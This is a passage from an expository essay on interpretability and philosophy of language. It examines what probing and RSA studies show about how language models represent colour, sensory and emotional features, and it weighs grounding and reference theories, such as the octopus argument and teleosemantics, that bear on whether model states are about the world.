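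$$\sqrt{(\Delta L)^2 + (\Delta a)^2 + (\Delta b)^2}$$

Reversing the sign of every $a$ leaves every distance unchanged. A system that represented all reds as greens and all greens as reds would therefore get a perfect score. A researcher would need evidence beyond the similarity pattern to detect the swap, such as which tomato the system picks when it has to choose a ripe one.

### Colour without sight

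Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared CIELAB with three older language models trained only on text. They used data in which 51 people had named each of 330 colour samples. For each of 18 common colour words, such as "red" and "violet", they averaged the CIELAB positions of the samples that people had given that name. They then put each word into 366 sentences built from the same few templates, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the models' activations.

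They measured the match in two ways. The first is the RSA score, Kendall's $\tau$, which compares the order of similarities in the two spaces. A $\tau$ of 0.24 means that 62% of comparisons come out in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The second is the selectivity of a linear probe for the CIELAB coordinates, with shuffled colours as the control.

| | RSA ($\tau$) | Linear probe (selectivity) |
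|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence counts, within 3 words | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| fastText (static embedding) | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| BERT, best layer | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| BERT, average over layers | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| ELECTRA, best layer | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| ELECTRA, average over layers | 0.16 | 0.76 |

Abdou and colleagues conclude that large-scale pretraining captures the structure of colour markedly better than simple methods. The table doesn't support this for RSA, where fastText does as well as the best layer of either model and better than their average layer. On the probe, the models do have an advantage, but it is small. Much of the match also comes from broad groups, such as violet being close to purple and far from olive, and the models don't consistently get the order within groups right.

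In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) studied newer models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used thousands of colour descriptions in several languages and measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, a relative of RSA that runs from 0 to 1. The match with CIELAB was between 0 and 0.2, peaking in the early to middle layers and falling sharply towards the output. Descriptions of the same colours in different languages matched each other much more closely, at 0.15 to 0.7. Loyola and colleagues conclude that models learn a geometry of colour language that is partly shared across languages but only weakly tied to perception.

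They also report that models classified colours with up to 96.7% accuracy at the layers where the match with CIELAB peaked. The information can therefore be present even when the match is weak. Similarity scores use the whole activation, so differences in wording or grammar can outweigh differences in colour, while a probe can pick out the few dimensions that matter. In the older models, 30 to 40 dimensions held nearly all the colour information that a probe could use. Some of the descriptions, such as "at Jacob's well", are also hard for anyone to match to a colour.

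The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is a 2024 proposal that different models converge on a shared structure, even when some learn from text and others from images. If this is right, text-only models should approach the structure of colour that a model could learn from pictures. The agreement between languages is weak evidence for such convergence, because one model processed all the languages and presumably trained on translations between them. A better test would compare text and image models trained separately.

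### Smell, taste and movement

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four commercial models to rate about 4,400 words on 18 dimensions that people had already rated. Seven dimensions, such as valence and concreteness, are not directly sensory. Six concern the senses, and five concern movement, such as how much people experience a thing with their hands or feet. The researchers tested whether a model's ratings matched one person's ratings as closely as another person's did. The table counts the dimensions on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

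| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not directly sensory (of 7) | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Senses (of 6) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (of 5) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The decline was less regular when Xu and colleagues compared similarity patterns with RSA. OpenAI's two models matched people slightly less well on the senses than on the non-sensory dimensions, and much less well on movement. Google's two models did badly on both the senses and movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that people describe movements less often in text, which would make movements harder for models to learn.

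GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. If training on images helps, GPT-4 and Gemini should improve most on dimensions that people associate with vision, such as how easy a thing is to picture. How strongly people associate a dimension with vision explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM.

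The images may not explain GPT-4's improvement, because GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. Taste provides a check, since people's ratings of taste are almost unrelated to their ratings of vision (a correlation of 0.01). GPT-3.5's agreement with individual people on taste was 2.79 standard deviations below the agreement between people, and GPT-4 reduced this gap to 0.05. Pictures can't show how food tastes, though they may help a model identify it. Gemini was trained on images, but its gap on vision was still 1.79 standard deviations.

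These experiments test models' questionnaire answers, which may differ from what the models represent. Wu, Conde and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on people's sensory and movement ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on a separate 1,572 (*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, 2026). The RSA match with people rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch sensory ratings raised the match on English words to 0.577.

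Training on a couple of thousand ratings could hardly teach GPT-4o-mini how other words relate to smell or touch, so the model probably already had much of the relevant information. Before this training, its ratings for vision had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. It is hard to believe that it lacked information about which things are visible, so it was probably using the scale differently. Training it on questions and answers about the senses instead improved its ratings much less. GPT-4o-mini can also process images, so the study doesn't show that text alone supplied the information.

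Ratings of isolated words also miss the effect of context. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, researchers had GPT-4 rate ambiguous words in context. Like people's ratings, its ratings differed more between contexts that gave a word different meanings, especially when those meanings were unrelated, like those of "bat" in baseball and zoology. GPT-4 must therefore use more than a fixed association between a word and a sense.

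### Equal predictions of brain activity

Models can also be tested on how well they predict people's brain activity, beyond matching their ratings. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) recorded the brain activity of one person telling eight stories in Mandarin, then of 22 people listening to them. They used magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. Another 20 people and five language models rated 766 words from the stories on ten dimensions, including space, movement, emotion and animacy (how alive something is).

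The researchers used the ratings to predict the speaker's brain activity, then used the result to predict the listeners' activity. Every set of ratings did better than random ones, and the models' ratings did about as well as people's. But the ten dimensions were related to each other differently in the models' ratings than in people's, most of all for animacy, emotion and how social a word is. Larger models were generally closer to people.

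Such differences can easily go unnoticed when predictions are equally good. Suppose one set of ratings gives each word an emotion score $e$ and an animacy score $a$, while another gives it $e + a$ and $a$. If a brain region responds with $2e + 3a$, a linear formula can predict the response equally well from the second set, as $2(e + a) + a$. But the two scores in the second set are much more alike, so the similarity pattern is different. RSA has the reverse problem, because patterns can match even when the contents differ.

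All five models' emotion ratings predicted some activity in listeners' brains that people's ratings on all ten dimensions did not, and this extra contribution didn't shrink in larger models. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that models capture emotion only partially, because they lack bodies and social lives. However, the gap could equally lie in the human ratings. The raters scored each word without its context and hadn't taken part in the brain recordings, so their scores may be an imperfect guide to what the listeners felt during the stories.

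## Whether these representations are about the world

Two unrelated sets of things can have the same pattern of similarity. Lisbon and Seville are close to each other and far from Oslo, just as pasta and noodles are like each other and unlike roses. If a model's activations match this pattern, the match alone doesn't make them about the cities, because they match the other set equally well. Philosophers disagree about what else is needed, and some of their answers would allow a model trained only on text to have it.

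### From dictionaries to vectors

In AI, this question goes back to the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would look up one string of characters and find only more strings. Harnad thought that the AI programs of his day were in the same position. They rearranged symbols according to rules, and the symbols meant something only because people interpreted them. He wanted to know how a program's symbols could have intrinsic meaning, which doesn't depend on an interpreter.

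A language model computes with vectors. Training gives words with similar uses nearby vectors, so the vectors aren't arbitrary in the way dictionary symbols are. But closeness is still a relation between vectors. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that Harnad's problem therefore returns as the question of what could connect any of these vectors to a thing outside the model. They also point out that researchers use "grounding" for five different things.

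| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and the thing it is about | a map of Paris and the city itself |
| Sensorimotor | a word and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "football" and representations of kicking a ball or seeing a pitch |
| Relational | a word and other words | "bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | two speakers' uses of a word | Noor checks whether a customer who asks for "milk" would accept oat milk |
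| Epistemic | a word and stored knowledge | MYCIN, an early medical program, looks up symptoms in its rules about blood infections |

Coelho Mollo and Millière single out referential grounding by ruling out the other kinds. Those connect one representation to another, which leaves open what makes either of them about the world. A mental picture of a dog can help to make the word "dog" about dogs only if the picture is already about dogs, and the same goes for a database entry or an understanding that two speakers share. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow a partial exception for logical words such as "and", which don't stand for things and whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences they permit. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that only referential grounding matters here but considers the problem unsolved.

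Harnad's own solution was sensorimotor grounding, which Coelho Mollo and Millière eliminate rather quickly. You can learn what a zebra is from the words "striped horse", but only if you already know what stripes and horses are, and Harnad would say you learned that by seeing them. Visual contact with horses, rather than the picture it leaves behind, ends the regress of defining words by other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this and ask why the contact has to be direct. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can talk and think about it.

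### The octopus and the bear

The best-known argument that text alone can't provide meaning comes from a 2020 paper by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, without ever seeing the islands. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what "bear" or "stick" stands for.

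The argument behind the story has three premises:

- Meaning is a relation between the form of language and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. Form includes any observable trace of language, such as marks, pixels or bytes.
- The text used to train a language model contains only form.
- Nobody can learn a relation from only one of its two sides.

The last premise is false if it means that text contains no information about the world. Othello-GPT learned to represent the board from lists of moves, and word counts alone are enough to put the months in order. Text is partly caused by the world, so it can carry information about the world, as smoke carries information about fire.

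The bear example doesn't help the argument much either. Whether the octopus can give useful advice depends on what it has overheard, and the two islanders may never have mentioned weapons. A model trained on much of the internet has processed a lot of text about sticks, bears and self-defence. Even if it gives good advice, a defender of the argument can still deny that its words mean anything, because the first premise is that meaning depends on what a speaker intends.

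*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* develops that reply. The same expression can refer to different things, and the speaker's intention determines which. If Noor says "I left it by the bank", she may mean a river bank even if her listener thinks of money. The paper generalizes from such cases to all expressions, then argues that language models lack the attitudes needed to give their outputs meaning.

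A model could have something that does part of this job. When it writes Noor's sentence, its activations at "bank" may distinguish rivers from money. Suppose researchers replaced the activation there with one from a story about money, and the model then wrote about a cashier instead of a boat. The original activation would then have determined how the model read the word and guided what it wrote next, much as an intention does. But somebody who thinks intentions require beliefs, desires and a mind would not call this an intention, and the experiment gives them no reason to.

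Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, argues against the division between form and meaning. Even a program that only follows rules has to identify each symbol and its position among the others, and he counts this as a minimal kind of semantic content. That may be right, but this content is about symbols, so a program that recognizes the string "bear" need not have a state about bears.

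### Meaning from relations among concepts

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill took the opposite approach in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), starting from the idea that a concept gets its meaning from its role, that is, from how it relates to other concepts. "Unicorn" means something even though no unicorns exist. Many of these relations can be recovered from text, and the geometry of a model's internal states seems to reproduce a lot of them. If all this is right, models have at least part of what meaning is, whether or not their states refer to anything.

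Probes and similarity measures bear on this view more directly than on any other, because they measure relations among internal states. In Gemma, the relations between scales such as kind–cruel and soft–hard closely match those in people's ratings. In Claude, the vectors for fear and anxiety lie close together.

However, static embeddings also have many of these relations, so a table of numbers would seem to have meaning too. Defenders of Piantadosi and Hill could accept this or require more than similarity. On many versions of the view, the relations that matter are inferences. For instance, somebody who has the concept of belief should infer from "Noor didn't see the swap" that she still thinks the pitcher contains oat milk. Llama can draw that conclusion, at least in simple stories, while a static table can't, and the patching experiments show some of the steps Llama takes.

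Coelho Mollo and Millière's objection to relational grounding still applies, because a network of concepts, however rich, contains only representations.

### A map and its mirror image

An example shows why relations alone can't determine what a map is about. An imaginary island has a port on its west coast and another on its east coast, 80 km apart, and an inland town 50 km from each. A system has three internal states, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The distance from $b$ to each of the others is 5, and the distance between $a$ and $c$ is 8.

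The state $b$ must correspond to the town. But $a$ could be the western port and $c$ the eastern one, or the other way round, and both readings fit perfectly. In general, let $f$ assign a place to each state so that the distances match, and let $g$ be any rearrangement of the places that leaves the distances between them unchanged. Then

$$D\bigl(g(f(a)),\,g(f(c))\bigr) = D\bigl(f(a),\,f(c)\bigr)$$

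where $D$ is the distance between two places. The reading that applies $f$ and then $g$ therefore fits exactly as well as $f$ does. Here, $g$ swaps the ports.

Real places are less symmetrical, so often only one way of matching the states to the places will fit. This removes only some of the ambiguity. Distances are the same on a map and in its mirror image, so we can't use them to work out which direction on the map is east.

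The computer scientist Anders Søgaard has proposed matching a language model's word vectors to a vision model's vectors for objects. *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (Eichholtz, 2023) describes evidence that the two spaces can have the same geometry. If the spaces are irregular enough, there may be only one good way to match them, which would link "dog" to pictures of dogs without anybody labelling the pictures. But this would link vectors to other vectors. The vision model's vectors would still need their own connection to dogs, presumably through the cameras that took the pictures, and reference would then depend on that causal connection.

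In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea adds a requirement that does more to decide between the two readings. He argues that a correspondence counts as representation only if the system exploits it. The relations between the system's internal states must guide what it does, and its success must depend on their match with relations in the world. Suppose a robot on the imaginary island is at the western port and in state $a$. To reach state $c$, it drives east, and it regularly arrives at the other port. If $a$ were about the eastern port, driving east would take the robot into the sea, so its success in using the map this way supports the reading in which $a$ is about the western port.

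This rules out some structures in language models. Llama-3.1-8B's circle of months, for example, matches the calendar, but the model doesn't seem to use it when adding months. The taxi model passes a test of this kind, because changing its internal representation of position changes its turns as expected from the street layout.

Unlike the robot, though, the taxi model only outputs words such as "E" and "W" and never drives anywhere. If we reflected Manhattan from east to west and swapped the meanings of all the direction words to match, every ride the model writes would still be legal. The model's use of its map is therefore equally successful in Manhattan and in mirror-Manhattan. To decide which of the two the map represents, we need something outside the model, such as the fact that the people who made the training data used "E" for east.

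### Words with a history

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen appeal to this kind of history in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), drawing on a theory of names associated with the philosopher Saul Kripke. Many people know the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms, which Richard Dedekind published first. When they say that Peano discovered the axioms, they are saying something false about Peano, not something true about Dedekind. Their word "Peano" refers to him because they got it from other people, in a chain of use that leads back to him.

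If names work like this, speakers can refer to somebody without having met him or being able to pick him out. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) summarizes the argument that language models are trained on words with histories of referring to things, rather than on bare shapes. When a model writes "Peano", it may therefore refer to Peano by continuing that history. Rhee describes a related argument by Koch (2025) that models can inherit reference this way, at least for proper names and certain other terms.

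A word's history can't be enough by itself to make it refer to something, or anything that copies words would succeed in referring. A program that picks words at random from a newspaper outputs words with histories, but few people would say that it is talking about the prime minister. In Kripke's account, somebody who learns a name must also intend to use it as the person they learned it from did. If you call your cat Napoleon, you start a new chain. Without some counterpart of that intention, it is unclear why a model's "Peano" continues the old chain instead of just being spelled the same way.

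Evidence about how models work could help here. A random word picker has nothing that connects one use of "Peano" to the next. A language model retrieves facts when it processes a name and can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, so its present use of a name depends in an organized way on many earlier uses. This is more like following a shared practice than copying at random, but whether it is enough depends on what the chain linking a name to its bearer requires.

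The argument also applies to words, and at most indirectly to activations. If the theory is right, a model's word "Timbuktu" refers to the city even if the model's internal estimate of its latitude is off by ten degrees, or if the model has no such estimate. A probe could therefore neither support nor undermine that conclusion.

New names are harder for the theory to explain. Suppose a model finds a fault in a program, calls it "the midnight bug" and uses the name for the rest of the conversation. Nobody has used the name for that fault before, so there is no chain of earlier uses to inherit. Either the name refers to nothing until a person adopts it, or the model can start a chain. If it can, something about the model must connect the name to the fault, and inheritance doesn't explain that connection.

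### States selected for tracking the world

Another answer appeals to the function of internal states. Dretske, whose strict definition of information leaves no room for error, also took this approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, he used function to try to separate the causes that determine what a state is about from those that only happen to affect it. On the usual account, a function comes from a history of selection. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. Similarly, some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges. When they respond to a drawing that suggests a triangle with no outline, they misrepresent the drawing by signalling an edge that isn't there.

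Coelho Mollo and Millière argue from this account to language models as follows:

- A state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing through causal links, and if selection has given it the function of carrying that information.
- People shape text through their dealings with the world, so a model trained on text can carry information about the world at second hand.
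- Training is a kind of selection, and it sometimes favours states because they track the world, not only because they track text.

The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which came out in February 2026, states the two conditions in the first premise and concludes that language models can meet both without images or bodies. Unlike the 2023 abstract, its abstract doesn't single out models trained on human feedback. In a blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière call fine-tuning their most straightforward case and are more tentative about models trained only to predict text.

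Fine-tuning here means the later training that developers use to make a model more helpful or accurate. In their example, judges compare pairs of replies and choose the more truthful one. A standard method, direct preference optimization, then adjusts the model to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the reply the judge preferred and $y_l$ is the one it rejected. $\pi$ is the probability the model now gives a reply, and $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave that reply before this training. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the model to its earlier behaviour, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely compared with the other.

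Timbuktu affects the training only through the judge's choice of the preferred reply, $y_w$. If judges look up the city's coordinates, training favours states that track its actual location, but if they rely on a common misconception, training favours states that track the misconception. In practice judges are right about many things and wrong about some, so the city's actual location and the location judges believe it has would both explain most of the selection.

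Coelho Mollo and Millière have a partial answer. They don't require perfect accuracy, since a state can have the function of tracking the world and sometimes fail. They also think traditional worries about pinning down a state's exact content are misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. But a scientific explanation should still account for what happens when the judges are wrong. If the model's internal latitude always matches what the judges believe, even when they are wrong, it is hard to see why we should describe it as being about the city.

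Next-token prediction makes this problem worse. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that there are far more descriptions than situations. A model can therefore predict text more efficiently by representing the situation than by memorizing the descriptions. This argument works well for Othello, where the game records contain no illegal moves and tracking the board is always the best way to predict the next one. But ordinary text contains mistakes. If most writers put Timbuktu in the wrong place, a model will predict their sentences better by putting it there too. Prediction favors tracking the facts only as far as the writers did, which is a good reason to limit the claim to certain restricted domains, as Coelho Mollo and Millière do.

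Grindrod (2024) objects that fine-tuning is too marginal to give models meaning they would otherwise lack, because they are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having meaning, since many simple animals have internal states with meaning. This answers the objection as stated, but a related problem remains. Fine-tuning changes a model that already has most of its internal states, so the direction for latitude might survive because it helps the model give true answers, or only because nothing in fine-tuning disturbed it. Its survival would count as selection only in the first case.

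Researchers could test this by fine-tuning one copy of a model to give accurate answers about places and another to give polite ones. They could then compare how well each copy preserves its map and how much its answers depend on it. If the copy trained for accuracy kept or improved its map while the other copy's map decayed, this would be evidence that rewarding accuracy selects for the map.

The selection account also implies that adding a camera or a body isn't enough to make a model's representations about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, meets the account's conditions, because its training rewards only correct matching. In SayCan, a language model plans actions for a robot, but the robot doesn't help meet the conditions either, because its successes and failures never change the language model. If developers instead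 train a model on whether a robot's actions achieve their goals, the training can select internal states because they help change the world as intended, without relying on a judge's opinion.

Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the blog post, objects that engineers also tune simple feedback controllers to guide successful behaviour. By the same reasoning, a thermostat's controller might have states about temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because they claim only that some states have content, not that the system understands anything. But the objection shows that having content in this sense is much less than some readers expected meaning to be.

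### Profiles instead of single links

Rhee argues that talk of states "hooking onto" the world makes reference look too simple. He uses the term "referential atomism" for the mistake of treating one expression tied to one thing as the basic case. We judge that somebody is talking about Paris by noticing that they can tell it apart from other places called Paris, accept corrections, explain how it relates to France, and return to it later in the conversation, rather than by inspecting a link in their head.

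Rhee therefore proposes that reference works through a referential profile, a structured set of descriptions, memories, inferences, feelings, social uses and ways of correcting mistakes. The profile lets an expression or a whole discussion converge on a thing or a situation. Human profiles include perception and memories of events, which language models lack. But people leave traces of their profiles in text, and training turns these traces into relations among a model's numbers. The profiles must share the same space, much like features in superposition, and the context determines which parts become active. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference that depends on human practice, but denies that they refer as humans do.

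The proposal fills a gap in the theory of inherited reference, which traces a word's history but doesn't explain how the model uses the word correctly now. It also fits the findings that a place name activates information about region and country, and that the emotion vectors respond to a whole situation, not only to a single word.

However, as an account of what makes something refer, it faces the problem that the Peano example posed for older theories. If someone's profile for "Peano" is mainly that he discovered those axioms, it fits Dedekind better, yet they are still talking about Peano. Sherlock Holmes also has a rich profile, with an address, a profession and a friend, but he never existed. Rhee can reply that he keeps the historical chain and adds the profile to it. But then the chain determines who "Peano" refers to, and the profile explains how people and models use the name.

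His argument from how we judge other speakers has a similar weakness. Accepting corrections and distinguishing cases are good evidence that somebody is referring to Paris, but they need not be what referring consists of, just as a fever is evidence of an infection but isn't the infection itself.

### What a probe could settle

The findings about places, beliefs and emotions bear on these theories in different ways.

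| If meaning or reference depends on… | Maps of places | Belief tracking | Emotion vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| a speaker's intentions | Little bearing | Models represent what characters think, which doesn't show that they intend anything themselves | They influence what a model writes, but the same vectors serve every character |
| relations among concepts | Some support, much of which static embeddings share | Better support, because the model links seeing to believing | Some support, since similar emotions have similar vectors |
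| a history of use | Not needed for "Oslo" to refer to Oslo | Little bearing, since invented people have no chain leading back to them | Covers the word "fear", not the vector |
| selection for tracking the world | Real things to track, but weak evidence that models use coordinates | Good evidence of a mechanism, but no real beliefs to track | Possible if training rewarded suitable replies to real users |

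The last row shows a trade-off between having strong evidence that a model uses a representation and having something real for it to represent. The patching experiments on beliefs are among the best evidence that a large language model uses a representation, but Noor doesn't exist, so the model has no real belief to track. Oslo exists, but nobody has shown that Llama-2 uses its coordinates for Oslo in a comparable way. Release dates are a better case, because the songs and films are real and steering along the curve for time changes the year the model predicts.

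If reference depends on history, no experiment on a finished model could settle whether its states refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière show this with a thought experiment about two models with identical parameters. One got its parameters through normal training, and the other got them when someone filled an untrained network with random numbers that happened to match. Every probe, patch and steering experiment would give the same result on both. Yet they hold that only the trained model's states refer to anything, because the other model has no history of causal links or selection. Even brief further training could begin to change that.

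In a variant, the second model gets the same parameters through next-token prediction alone. If prediction selects some states for tracking the world, those states would refer in both models, but any that need fine-tuning to refer would do so only in the first. The two models would produce the same sentences but differ in how much of that text was about the world.

Some philosophers regard such consequences as a reason to explain representation without appealing to history. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, reports that the dependence on history has been severely criticized and has prompted alternatives based on an ahistorical notion of function, but argues that all of these face a dilemma of their own. Interventions can't settle whether history is needed, because they test the effects of altering part of the present mechanism and can't change its past.

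Experiments still constrain the historical theories. If a model has no state that varies with a city's location, training can't have selected a state for tracking that location. Researchers can also compare copies of a model saved during training to see when a state appeared and what kind of training strengthened it. This gives them evidence about selection that they can't get from the finished model alone.

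Researchers may have been looking for the wrong contents. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states could be about features of the world that don't match human concepts, since its training differs so much from a person's life. Probes can easily miss these features because researchers usually choose which property to look for in advance. When Modell used the data to identify the property, the function of location that was easiest to read from Llama-2 was neither latitude nor longitude. A model could track where places are without having any state that is about latitude.
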